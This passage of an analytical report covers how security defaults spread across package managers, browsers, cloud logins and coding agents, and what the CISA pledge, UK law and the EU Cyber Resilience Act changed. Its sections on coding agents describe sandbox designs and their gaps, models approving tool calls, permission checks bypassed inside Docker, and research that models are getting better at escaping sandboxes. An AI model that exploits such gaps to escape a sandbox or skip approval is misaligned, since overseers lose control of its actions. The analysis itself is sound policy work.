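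### Why the default is spreading slowly

Release cooldowns have spread much more as an option, which doesn't affect people who ignore it, than as a default, which affects every user, including those whose builds it breaks.

| Tool | Option available | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | July 2025 | July 2026, three days |
| pnpm | September 2025 | April 2026, one day |
| Yarn | September 2025 | May 2026, one day |
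| npm | February 2026 | Not by October 2026 |
| Cargo | November 2026 | No |

pnpm turned on a one-day cooldown in version 11. InfoQ's *pnpm 11 rc release* (2026) dates the trial version to April and notes that this default drew much of the discussion. The change came within weeks of the hijacks of Trivy, LiteLLM and Axios, which Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, places within a span of under two weeks in March. That may be a coincidence, since pnpm had been tightening its defaults for over a year.

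Yarn's timeline suggests more strongly that an attack prompted its cooldown. The TanStack attack happened on 11 May 2026. The next day, Yarn reminded its followers that it could filter out newly published packages and called that a good idea for work projects. A week later it released version 4.15, with a default one-day cooldown for new projects. Yarn's default came only about a month after pnpm's. npm still has no default cooldown.

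In April, *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* (mcollina, 2026) predicted that npm 12 would turn the cooldown on by default. npm 12 arrived in July with several stricter defaults, but npm's changelog doesn't list a cooldown among them. In October, Holloran's *Dependency Cooldowns* confirmed that it was still off. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, leaving the cooldown off by default means that most projects effectively don't have one.

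npm has the same owner as Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, and GitHub made the opposite choice there. Six days after npm 12 came out, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced that Dependabot would wait three days before proposing a new version. GitHub said this suited people who move between tools, since others in the community had settled on three days too. Security updates are exempt.

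The difference is probably that a Dependabot update proposed three days late stops nobody's work, while a package manager that refuses a version can make an installation fail, possibly with a poor explanation. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*, a notice to companies that store packages on JFrog's servers, shows the message npm prints in this case. According to the message, no matching version exists from before a certain time, and the user has most likely asked for a version that doesn't exist. A developer who had never chosen a cooldown could spend an afternoon looking for the cause.

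Default cooldowns have generally been easier to introduce in update tools. Renovate includes a three-day wait for npm packages in its recommended configuration, and Snyk, a security company, imposes a wait of 21 days, which users cannot change, on its automatic upgrade proposals. Microsoft's VS Code editor waits two hours before automatically updating extensions, but exempts trusted publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

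The two package managers that did change their defaults softened them. Yarn limited its default to new projects. When no version in the requested range is old enough, pnpm by default adds the too-new version to the project's list of exceptions and continues the installation, which its release notes call loose mode. If the user writes the same one-day limit into the settings, pnpm becomes strict and stops instead, so two projects with the same waiting time can have different protection. Loose mode still protects against the usual hijack, because an older version is available and pnpm picks it.

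Holloran reports that the most common complaint about pnpm 11 concerned Dependabot, which proposed each new version as soon as it appeared. When a project's automated tests tried to install that version, pnpm rejected it as too new. Dependabot's three-day wait should prevent most of these failures for projects on pnpm's one-day default, but not for those that chose a one-week wait.

npm hasn't explained why it left its cooldown off. Breakage is the obvious guess. Another possibility follows from Paterson's objection. So many developers use npm that if it made everyone wait, far fewer people would be installing new releases on their first day, and the early warnings that come from users would become rarer.

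### Fourteen names for one setting

Seth Larson, who asked Nesbitt for the survey, wanted every tool to support a global setting with the same name and a simple duration such as seven days, but Nesbitt counted at least fourteen names for it. pnpm calls it `minimumReleaseAge`, npm `min-release-age`, Yarn `npmMinimalAgeGate` and uv `exclude-newer`.

The differences in units between package managers are more dangerous than the differences in setting names. pnpm counts in minutes, npm in days and Bun in seconds. A one-day cooldown is 1440 in pnpm. A user who copied that number into npm would set a cooldown of almost four years and soon notice the mistake. In Bun, the same number would set a cooldown of 24 minutes, and the user wouldn't notice until an attack got through.

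Some cooldown settings had no effect. Yarn's documentation offered durations such as "7d", but mcollina found that a bug made Yarn silently ignore the "d". pnpm 10 ignored the cooldown if any package in a shared project had a particular lockfile setting. In November 2026, Nesbitt reported that pnpm had fixed another bug that could make it skip the check. After attackers compromised Nx, a build tool, the investigation noted that an old version of pnpm had ignored the team's cooldown setting without warning them, according to Nesbitt.

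pnpm 12 now stops with an error when it finds a setting it doesn't recognise, which would catch a misspelling but not an outdated copy of pnpm. Nesbitt credits npm 12 with the same change. npm's changelog is more cautious. Unknown settings in `.npmrc`, the file where most projects would put a cooldown, still produce only a warning unless the user chooses strict checking.

The tools also differ in which versions they check. Bun applies the cooldown only when it chooses a new version, not to versions already in the lockfile, whereas pnpm rechecks every lockfile entry. Both treat a version with no publication date as old enough, so a company's private registry that omits dates inadvertently disables the protection. A commenter on mcollina's guide added that `npx` and `bunx`, which download a package and run it immediately, apparently ignore the cooldown. Developers often start MCP servers with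 `npx`, so a coding agent may still use a tool published minutes earlier, even in a project with a cooldown.

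## Do standards and shared code carry defaults between vendors?

Standards and shared code have spread security features between rival vendors fairly well, but they have been much worse at spreading defaults. A vendor that adopts a standard or a shared component usually still decides which settings new users start with. Release cooldowns spread without a common specification, and one setting ended up with at least fourteen names and three units of time. Standards and shared code should prevent such inconsistency, because one decision can reach many products at once.

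### Trusted publishing

Developers often publish packages from an automated job, and for years that job needed a stored password or a long-lived token. Anyone who stole the token could publish in the developer's name until somebody revoked it, which is how the Shai-Hulud worm moved from package to package. Trusted publishing removes the stored secret. It uses OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one online service confirm an identity to another. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation sets out the steps in a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group:

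1. The maintainer tells the package registry which code repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, the service that runs it, such as GitHub, issues a signed token naming the repository and the workflow.
3. The registry checks the signature, checks that the token was meant for this registry, and compares the details with what the maintainer registered.
4. The registry then gives the workflow a temporary publishing token, which soon expires.

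An attacker who steals the temporary token has little time to use it. Trusted publishing can't stop an attacker who gains control of the approved workflow, because the request still comes from the repository and workflow that the registry accepts.

The idea came from cloud services. GitHub's workflows could already log in to Amazon's and Google's clouds this way, according to the PackagingCon slides *Securing your Package Ecosystem with Trusted Publishing* (2023). *Trusted publishing* (2023), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes its year of joint work with PyPI, the Python registry. PyPI opened the feature to maintainers on 20 April 2023, the day it published *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'*. By April 2024, RubyGems and Dart's pub.dev supported it too. npm and Rust's crates.io followed in July 2025, and .NET's NuGet that September. npm was slow to adopt it, considering that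 its owner, GitHub, runs the login service that PyPI's first trusted publishers relied on.

Larson's OpenSSF guide can't have prompted RubyGems or pub.dev to adopt trusted publishing. Gooding (2024), in *Adoption of Trusted Publishers Growing Among Open Source Package Repositories*, reported the guide's release in August 2024, months after both registries had the feature. The guide would have helped later registries avoid some mistakes. For example, a registry that recognises a GitHub account only by name would trust a stranger who claimed the name after the original owner gave it up. Larson advises registries to look up the account's permanent number when the maintainer sets up publishing, and to check that number as well as the name. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* also explains the design for developers of other registries.

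Trusted publishing spread as an option. PyPI describes it as complementing its older tokens, so a maintainer who does nothing keeps the old method. Larson counts more than 13,000 PyPI projects that switched voluntarily, out of several hundred thousand. Trail of Bits reported within weeks of the launch that some critical packages were using trusted publishing, so the share of downloads it protects is probably much larger than the share of projects.

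### SameSite cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, often to keep the user logged in. Browsers used to send a site's cookies with every request to that site, even when a different site triggered the request. If a user was logged in to a bank, a malicious page could submit a hidden form to the bank's transfer page, and the browser would attach the user's login cookie. Security engineers call this attack cross-site request forgery.

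A site can prevent the attack by giving its cookies a SameSite label. `Strict` withholds the cookie from every request that starts on another site. `Lax` lets the browser send it when the user follows an ordinary link, but not with forms submitted from other sites or with embedded content. `None` keeps the old behaviour. Browsers treated a cookie with no label as `None`, so sites whose developers didn't know about the label got no protection.

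In 2019 Mike West, an engineer at Google, proposed that browsers treat unlabelled cookies as `Lax`. His proposal was an internet draft, a working document for the body that maintains the internet's technical standards. Chrome began applying the rule in February 2020, paused in April to avoid breaking essential websites during the pandemic, and resumed in July. Sites that relied on cross-site cookies, such as embedded payment and login services, had to label them or stop working. Chrome also softened the rule because some login systems need unlabelled cookies to be sent with forms submitted from other sites. It still sends them with those forms for two minutes after they are set.

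Microsoft's Edge followed later in 2020. Edge is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, so Microsoft inherited the change and would have had to do extra work to avoid it. Mozilla wrote the rule into Firefox but left it off for ordinary users. Apple's Safari instead began blocking all third-party cookies, which embedded content from other sites relies on, in March 2020. This doesn't stop a forged form that sends the whole page to the bank's site, so Safari users still depend on the bank to label its cookies.

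The two cases turned out differently mainly because of who had to adapt to the change. A registry that added trusted publishing broke nothing, since maintainers who ignored it carried on as before. A browser that changed its cookie default could break sites whose owners had done nothing, and users tend to blame the browser when a site works elsewhere. Google could take that risk because Chrome had well over half the market and site owners had to adjust. Their adjustments should have made the same change easier for Mozilla, which nevertheless held back. Every browser maker had the same draft, but the default spread reliably only where products shared the code.

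### What MCP requires of an agent

Coding agents already have a widely shared standard in MCP. An MCP server offers tools, such as searching a database or sending a message, and the agent's application connects to it as a client. Some servers run on the user's machine, and others are reachable over the web.

MCP's specification separates requirements from recommendations. In the November 2025 revision, authorization was optional. The revision recommended that web-based servers offering it follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting a program limited access on someone's behalf. These servers had to reject tokens issued for a different service and could not pass a client's token on to another service behind them. Local servers were not covered by this scheme and took their credentials from environment variables.

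The rules on consent are worded more strictly. The specification's overview says that an application must get the user's explicit consent before it uses any tool or shares the user's data with a server, but notes that the protocol cannot enforce this. The detailed section on tools only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. MCP itself does contain one cautious default. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a client that follows the specification assumes that an unlabelled tool may change or delete things. But the labels are hints, which the specification tells clients not to trust unless they trust the server, and each client decides how to handle a destructive tool.

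Much of a coding agent's behaviour falls into that gap. Anthropic's auto mode and Cursor's Auto-review let a model approve tool calls, although the specification recommends that a person be able to refuse them. The vendors can argue that users consented by accepting the mode, but that argument is weak for users who only kept the default. MCP's security guidance also recommended running local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges. Copilot's command-line version does so once the user turns its sandbox on. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so local servers have the user's full access by default, even though Anthropic created MCP.

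Surveys of MCP servers found weak protection. In July 2025 the security company Knostic located 1,862 servers exposed on the internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. Later that year another company, Astrix, examined about 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived keys, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

Neither survey measures non-compliance well, because authorization was optional and a server that let anyone in could still comply with the specification. Many of the servers in Astrix's sample run locally, where the specification advised against using its OAuth scheme, and some are probably abandoned experiments. The figures show how little the standard required. If it had required web servers to use authentication, clients would at least have had a reason to refuse those that didn't.

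### NIST, OWASP and the Agentic AI Foundation

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, including how to limit what an agent can reach. The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre circulated a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. These documents contain questions and project proposals, but no recommended default sandbox setting or permission mode for new users.

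OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025 that comes closer to naming a default. The risks it lists include agents misusing their tools and running unintended code. It advises developers to isolate generated code and to give an agent no more autonomy than its task needs, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to agents. But the advice is for anyone who builds an agent, and vendors can accept all of it and still disagree about how much autonomy a coding task needs. OpenAI could cite it to justify turning on Codex's sandbox, as could Anthropic to justify auto mode.

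The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, and the payments company Block contributed its agent, goose. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files that give agents instructions about a project. Because ownership is shared, no vendor can change MCP alone. None of the three requires other vendors to sandbox their agents or make them ask permission before acting.

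There is little evidence that standards changed vendors' defaults. Wiesen says OpenAI worked on a Windows sandbox because Windows users had poor options without one. GitHub presented the general release of Copilot's sandbox as a way to allow more autonomous work within clear boundaries. Neither cites a standard. That omission proves little, but a vendor promoting a security feature has good reason to mention any standard it meets. The timing also suggests that OWASP's list did not prompt the earliest changes, because OpenAI and Cursor had both released sandboxes before OWASP published it.

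### MXC and the gap in Windows

Shared code takes less work for a vendor to adopt than a standard, because someone else has already written it. Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC), the component behind Copilot's sandbox, is the most ambitious attempt so far to give many agents the same sandbox.

Windows lacked a sandbox that suited coding agents. According to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026), OpenAI published Wiesen's account of the problem on 13 May 2026. OpenAI had rejected the tools that Windows offered:

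- **AppContainer** restricts a program that knows in advance what it needs, whereas Codex may run any developer tool.
- **Windows Sandbox** starts a disposable virtual machine, away from the user's real files and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it.
- **Integrity labels** would have marked the project folder as open to every low-trust program on the machine, and not only to Codex.

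OpenAI therefore wrote its own sandbox, the one that runs commands under separate Windows accounts.

Microsoft released a preview of MXC as open-source code at its developer conference on 2 June, less than three weeks after Wiesen's account appeared. An application that uses MXC writes a policy listing the files and network access a command may have. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the source code and counted ten methods for enforcing such a policy, ranging from ordinary process restrictions to small virtual machines. One of the ten was only a placeholder. MXC uses bubblewrap by default on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, though its Seatbelt support was still experimental in June.

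On Windows, MXC by default first tries a new Windows function that applies the whole policy at once. If the machine doesn't have that function, MXC falls back on AppContainer, which OpenAI had rejected for Codex. In a standard build, the fallback changes the permissions on the user's real files and undoes the changes afterwards, a drawback Wiesen also describes in OpenAI's own design. So two computers with the same MXC policy can enforce it in different ways.

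MXC does address a problem that had pushed OpenAI towards separate accounts. Windows Firewall couldn't distinguish the commands Codex launched from everything else the user ran. AppContainer gives each sandboxed program its own identity, and Holmwood found code in MXC that attaches firewall rules to that identity. But MXC's instructions at the time listed filtering by network address as unsupported on Windows, so the code may not have been ready for use.

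The early version of MXC came with a warning from Microsoft that some of the policies it generated were "overly permissive" and that none should yet be treated as a security boundary. But Copilot's sandbox preview, released the same day, already depended on MXC. Crabbox, an outside project that optionally runs users' commands through MXC, repeated the warning in its *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*. Microsoft declared MXC generally available on 7 October.

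Holmwood also found an emergency fix in MXC. One of MXC's methods creates a separate Windows account for the agent and shares chosen folders with it. Sharing a top-level folder, such as a whole drive, would have given the agent access to everything inside it, so MXC now silently drops such requests. The programmers acknowledge in comments that some other ways of writing the same path get past the filter. A repair to MXC can reach every product that uses it, but those products share the flaw until they update.

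### Who uses MXC, and with what defaults

Microsoft owns GitHub, so Copilot's adoption of MXC is weaker evidence of spread between vendors than adoption outside the company. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) reported in June that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, was running its main components in MXC on Windows, and that NVIDIA had built the Windows version of its agent sandbox, OpenShell, on MXC. OpenAI was more tentative, with Wiesen saying in a statement for the announcement that MXC allowed OpenAI to explore new ways of running code safely.

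*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists Codex among the products that supported MXC by October, along with Copilot, OpenClaw, OpenShell and the online coding service Replit. It also lists two companies that make tools for running or training models, LM Studio's developer and Unsloth AI. Microsoft expected Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and others to follow. That is quick adoption for four months, but the list comes from Microsoft's promotion of MXC, and "supporting" MXC can mean anything from running every command in it to offering it as an option.

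MXC doesn't carry a default, because each product has to call it and supply the policy. The worked example in MXC's instructions blocks outgoing connections, as does Codex. GitHub released Copilot's sandbox switched off, and when it is on, it allows outgoing connections unless the user says otherwise. If Copilot and Codex both ran their commands through MXC on the same laptop, an install script could contact an outside server from Copilot's sandbox but not from Codex's.

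In its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft leaves developers and administrators to decide what an agent may reach. It requires only that the policy stay outside the agent's control, so that the agent can't grant itself more access. Microsoft designed MXC this way because it wants one component to serve coding agents, office assistants and whole agents that run for days. It could have made the strict choice easier by shipping a recommended policy for coding agents that a vendor would have to loosen deliberately.

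Shared code still makes it easier to adopt a stricter default later. Microsoft plans to add small virtual machines to MXC, because research suggests that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. OpenAI had to design its own boundary for Windows, but a vendor that already uses MXC could move to the stronger one without doing so. MXC also reduces uneven support across operating systems, which is one reason for leaving a sandbox off. If Anthropic adopts MXC as Microsoft expects, Claude Code should no longer need WSL2 for its sandbox on Windows.

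### Other shared sandboxes

Microsoft had tried to share a sandbox before MXC. In August 2025, it released Wassette (Microsoft, 2025), an open-source program that runs MCP tools inside WebAssembly, a format that isolates code from the rest of the machine. Wassette works with any agent that supports MCP, but each tool must be a WebAssembly component, and most programs a coding agent runs are not. MXC accepts ordinary programs, so existing agents can adopt it far more easily.

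In October 2025, Anthropic published the code behind Claude Code's sandbox as an open-source package called sandbox runtime. Anyone can use it to run another program under its limits, which by default block network access and all file writes but allow nearly all file reads. None of the other three large coding agents uses it, since OpenAI and Cursor wrote their own sandboxes and GitHub uses Microsoft's. Even Claude Code's users don't get the network block by default, because Claude Code doesn't run the package until the user turns the sandbox on.

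Other products wrap the whole agent from outside, so they don't need the vendor's agreement. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) compares several and finds that they differ mainly in how they confine the agent. Docker Sandboxes, the best known, gives each agent a small virtual machine. OpenShell uses either a container or a small virtual machine, and nono relies on Landlock and Seatbelt, much as the vendors' own sandboxes do. Vyskočil and colleagues consider it a drawback that Docker's product is closed-source, and they offer their own open-source environment, Terok, as an alternative.

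An outside wrapper such as Docker Sandboxes protects only the developers who install it and start the agent through it, and they are probably the ones who already worry about what an agent might do. A wrapper can also loosen the agent's own defaults. In early 2026, Docker started Claude Code with its permission checks bypassed, on the reasoning that the virtual machine would contain any damage. That makes sense for the rest of the laptop, but the project folder is shared with the virtual machine, so the agent can still wipe it without asking.

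Businesses may get a common default sooner than individuals. Microsoft says Intune, its service for managing company computers, will soon let administrators set rules for the containers that MXC-based agents create on Windows 11. An employer could then write one policy for Codex, Copilot and any other agent that uses MXC, instead of learning each vendor's settings. The policy would apply only to computers the employer manages and to agents whose vendors have chosen to use MXC.

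## What have government pledges and laws changed?

Governments have helped change the defaults for passwords and logins, but there is no sign that any pledge or law had changed a default in a coding agent by December 2026. The main American effort was a voluntary pledge that hundreds of companies signed but few reported on. The law most likely to cover coding agents is the EU's, but its rule on default settings doesn't apply until December 2027.

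### The Secure by Design pledge

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a campaign called Secure by Design in April 2023. The Biden administration wanted to shift the burden of security from users to software companies, and CISA tried to do it by persuasion. On 8 May 2024, CISA announced that 68 software makers had signed a pledge. As CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* sets out, each company promises a good-faith effort over the following year towards seven goals:

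- more customers using multi-factor authentication
- fewer default passwords, meaning passwords that every copy of a product shares
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- more customers installing security patches
- a public policy that lets outsiders test the products and report flaws
- fuller and faster public records of vulnerabilities
- better logs, so that customers can find evidence of a break-in

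A company that signs CISA's pledge chooses which products to start with and how to measure its progress. To meet the goal on multi-factor authentication, it can turn the protection on by default, or it can leave the default unchanged and show a banner that repeatedly reminds customers to turn it on, which CISA calls a "seat belt chime". A company that makes no measurable progress is encouraged to tell CISA why. CISA doesn't enforce the pledge or check whether companies keep it.

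CISA had wanted more. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its original version contained firmer commitments, and industry executives pushed back.

### How many signed, and how many reported

The CISA pledge was popular, with 248 signers by November 2024. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) reports 367 in July 2026. Bright Defense is a security company that sells help with reviewing signers, but it cites CISA's own list, and its figure fits the earlier growth.

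Far fewer companies published results than signed the pledge. In The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped lead the programme, counted "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports after six months. Most signers still had months left to report, so the first anniversary is a better test. In mid-2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies, out of nearly 300 signers. Many signers had joined late and weren't due to report yet, but even if all ten came from the original 68, only about 15% of that group had reported.

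The list is incomplete because it omits Okta, which sells login services to businesses and published a detailed report after its first year under the pledge. The true number of reports is therefore higher. It is probably still too low to support the claim by Okta's security chief, Bradbury, in *Okta’s Secure by Design Pledge* that most signers had made significant strides in documenting their progress.

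Cable had decided against removing companies that fell behind, because he wanted customers to notice who had published nothing. This couldn't work well because, as the missing Okta report shows, a customer looking at CISA's page could not tell a company that had done nothing from one that CISA had failed to list. Cable also planned to have an independent organisation assess the signers, so that CISA would not have to judge companies it was trying to win over.

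Without an assessor, companies graded themselves. The security company Sophos told The Record in late 2024 that it had met the "core requirements" of all seven goals. According to Bright Defense, Sophos said in July 2025 that it had not fully realised every goal.

### What Okta and AWS changed

Unlike most signers, Okta and Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave dates for the changes they made. AWS began with the root user, the login with complete access to a customer's cloud account. The dates below come from AWS (2025) and Bradbury.

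| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AWS | Root users of an organisation's main account must use multi-factor authentication |
| June 2024 | AWS | The same for accounts outside any organisation |
| August 2024 | Okta | New sign-in rules for the administrators' console require multi-factor authentication |
| August 2024 | Okta | An administrator's session works only from the network address used at sign-in |
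| March 2025 | Okta | Sessions last at most 24 hours, and new sign-in rules start with two factors |
| April 2025 | Okta | Administrators must prove their identity again before changing security policies |
| May 2025 | Okta | The same check applies to creating new access tokens |
| June 2025 | AWS | Root users of the remaining accounts must use multi-factor authentication |

Okta made the March changes in its newer product first, and some reached the older one in May. Most of Okta's changes were new defaults for new customers, but it made multi-factor authentication compulsory for the administrators' console, including for existing customers. About 91% of administrators already used it by late 2024, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*, so the requirement affected a small minority. Bringing them in took a lot of work, because some of these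 customers signed in through other companies' systems and Okta had to build new features before it could include them. Bradbury writes that the last 5–10% of coverage for any protection almost always took more resources than everything before it.

In July 2024 Okta released a safer version of the program that connects its service to a customer's staff directory. Within 90 days, 44% of customers had updated. The share rose to 83% after Okta said it might drop support for older versions, though some of those customers would have updated eventually anyway. A separate campaign to reassure customers about automatic updates raised adoption by only 6%.

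### What would have happened without the pledge

AWS had planned its first two steps before the pledge existed. In October 2023, seven months before the pledge launched, AWS announced in *Secure by Design* that root users of main accounts would need multi-factor authentication from mid-2024. AWS said it would extend the rule during 2024 to other cases, such as accounts outside any organisation. Chris Betz, then its security chief, told The Record that AWS was already "well aligned" with the pledge on the day it signed. Sophos had made multi-factor authentication compulsory for all users beforehand, and the network security company Fortinet had already met several of the pledge's goals.

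AWS's competitors were also moving toward requiring multi-factor authentication. When AWS made its announcement, none of the three largest cloud companies required it by default, according to CIO Dive. Microsoft began requiring it for Azure users in mid-October 2024, five months after AWS's first step. TechTarget reported that Google Cloud would phase in its requirement from November 2024 to the end of 2025, and that all three companies had been discussing such rules for some time. The requirements covered different groups of users, so the gap of five or six months is only a rough measure of adoption lag. All three companies also signed the pledge, so there is no comparable cloud company that didn't sign.

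The best evidence that the pledge mattered is AWS's last step, a specific, dated change to a default that the company says it made partly because of the pledge. The 2023 announcement didn't mention the subsidiary accounts inside an organisation. Amy Herzog, AWS's security chief by June 2025, said that AWS had extended the rule to them "to further support" the pledge, as Lyons reported for The Register. AWS had reasons to flatter a government programme at its own conference, though, and it might well have extended the rule anyway.

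Bradbury gives a similar account of Okta, where having to show progress gave his team a reason to look for exceptions in protections the company had considered finished. Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices after signing the pledge, and its security chief said that more customers installed patches as a result.

CISA's campaign may also have influenced AWS before the pledge existed. AWS announced its plan in October 2023 under the title "Secure by Design", a name CISA had been using for its campaign for six months. CIO Dive linked AWS's decision to the government's pressure on cloud companies.

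Cable claimed only that companies were making small improvements faster than they otherwise would have. That seems right for a handful of large companies whose security teams were already pushing for the same changes. For the hundreds of signers that published nothing, there is no evidence either way.

### The programme after 2025

Cable left CISA at the end of the Biden administration. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two officials who ran the programme, announced in April 2025 that they were leaving too. By then, companies were complaining that CISA was in effect trying to regulate software. In March the software industry's main trade group had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it didn't name the programme. CISA's acting director said that the approach would "evolve" and that the agency remained committed to its principles.

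The pledge stayed open to new signers. The security company Snyk (2025) announced that it had joined in August of that year, and dozens of others followed or had joined shortly before. Cable had hoped to toughen the pledge in its second year by requiring signers to drop practices that the government lists as bad, but in July 2026 it still had the same seven goals. CISA has since labelled the pledge's launch announcement as archived content, and Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described the agency in October as still recovering from major cuts to its workforce.

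Lord and Zabierek have carried on outside government through the Software Safety Institute, a non-profit they launched on 9 November 2026 to measure the state of software security and change the incentives that reward speed over safety (Zabierek and Lord, 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*). DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, presents it as a continuation of their work on the pledge. It could become the independent assessor that Cable wanted, but it was asking for donations at launch.

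### Which makers of coding agents signed

Microsoft, GitHub, Google and AWS, which all offer coding agents, signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge. A version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* with 267 companies does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor or Cognition. The list has since grown by about a hundred names, so one of them may have joined later.

The pledge commits its signers to very little that affects an agent's permissions. None of its seven goals mentions sandboxes, approval prompts or AI agents, so a vendor could achieve every goal and still ship an agent that runs any command with the user's full access. GitHub signed, and Copilot's sandbox was off by default in October 2026. OpenAI and Cursor, which weren't among the 267 signers, had theirs on by default. These vendors are too few to show that signing makes no difference, but the pledge gave GitHub no reason to turn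 the sandbox on by default.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023. These dealt mainly with testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content, and included no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept their promises.

### The UK's ban on shared passwords

CISA's pledge only discourages default passwords, but the UK has banned shared ones on connected consumer devices since 29 April 2024. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations, each device must come with its own password or make the user set one. Manufacturers may not generate the passwords with a simple counter or from public information, because attackers could guess them. The law also requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates.

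A company that sold home routers with the administrator password "admin" on every unit would not violate CISA's pledge, even if it had signed, because the pledge covers enterprise software and excludes consumer devices. Selling the router would be illegal in the UK, where the regulator can order a recall and impose a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The UK rule took effect about seven and a half years after Mirai hijacked devices through their factory-set passwords. A similar California rule took effect in January 2020. These laws were feasible partly because a shared password is easy to define and an inspector can find one by reading the manual. They don't cover coding agents, which aren't consumer devices and don't depend on factory-set passwords.

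### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. Its essential requirements include a "secure by default configuration" to which users can reset the product. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. The act is more specific about security updates, which products should, where applicable, install automatically unless the user opts out.

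The EU's Cyber Resilience Act became law in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The requirement for secure defaults applies from 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then are exempt from it until the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The exemption is unlikely to last long for coding agents because vendors change them so often.

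| | CISA pledge | UK password rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Enterprise software from companies that sign | Connected consumer devices | Most connected hardware and software |
| Rule on defaults | Progress towards seven goals | No shared passwords | Secure default configuration |
| Applies from | May 2024 | 29 April 2024 | 11 December 2027 |
| Maximum fine | None | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue |
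| Coding agents | Only if the vendor signs, and no goal covers permissions | Not covered | Very probably covered if installed on the user's computer |

The act very probably covers the command-line and desktop versions of Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, because each is commercial software that connects to a network. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to work. An agent that runs only on the vendor's servers, and that customers use through a website, is generally a service and falls outside the act. Open-source software that nobody sells or makes money from is exempt. Codex's command-line version is open source, but OpenAI offers it as a way to use its paid models, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

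The act doesn't specify which settings are secure for a coding agent. The manufacturer assesses the risks of its own product and applies the requirements accordingly, and for most ordinary software it can certify its own compliance. If Anthropic had to do this with Claude Code's defaults as they stood in late 2026, it could argue that auto mode, with the sandbox off, is a secure configuration, and cite its study in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands. A regulator could answer that the act also requires manufacturers to limit the damage from a successful attack, which an automated reviewer can't do once it has approved the wrong command, and that Codex and Cursor ship with a sandbox on. Those defaults would then be evidence that a safer default was practical, and Anthropic would need a better reason for differing than user convenience.

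No court or regulator has yet had to settle such a dispute under the act, so this is a guess about how it might work. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that manufacturers can follow to show compliance, and a standard that named sandboxing would be far more effective than the general rule. Vendors are already preparing. For example, *Why "secure by design" is the new standard for open source* (Zhukov, 2026) offers advice on complying from Red Hat, a large supplier of open-source software.

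A vendor could also satisfy the act by giving stricter defaults only to European users. Maintaining two sets costs money, but it is quite possible, since Anthropic already gives different customers different starting modes.

### What governments advise about agents

In 2025 governments mostly gave advice about AI systems in general. The UK published a voluntary code of practice for the security of AI that January. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance specifically about agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

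The agencies are cautious. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Several of their recommendations bear directly on the defaults of coding agents:

- An agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.
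- Operators should isolate agents to limit the damage when one fails.
- A person should approve actions where mistakes are costly, such as deleting critical records or sending data out over the network.
- The system's designers or operators should decide when human approval is necessary, and should not leave that to the agent.
- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

Among the main coding agents, Codex comes closest to the agencies' advice on network access, because it prompts for approval of commands that need the network. Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox when the sandbox can't start, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice to fail safely.

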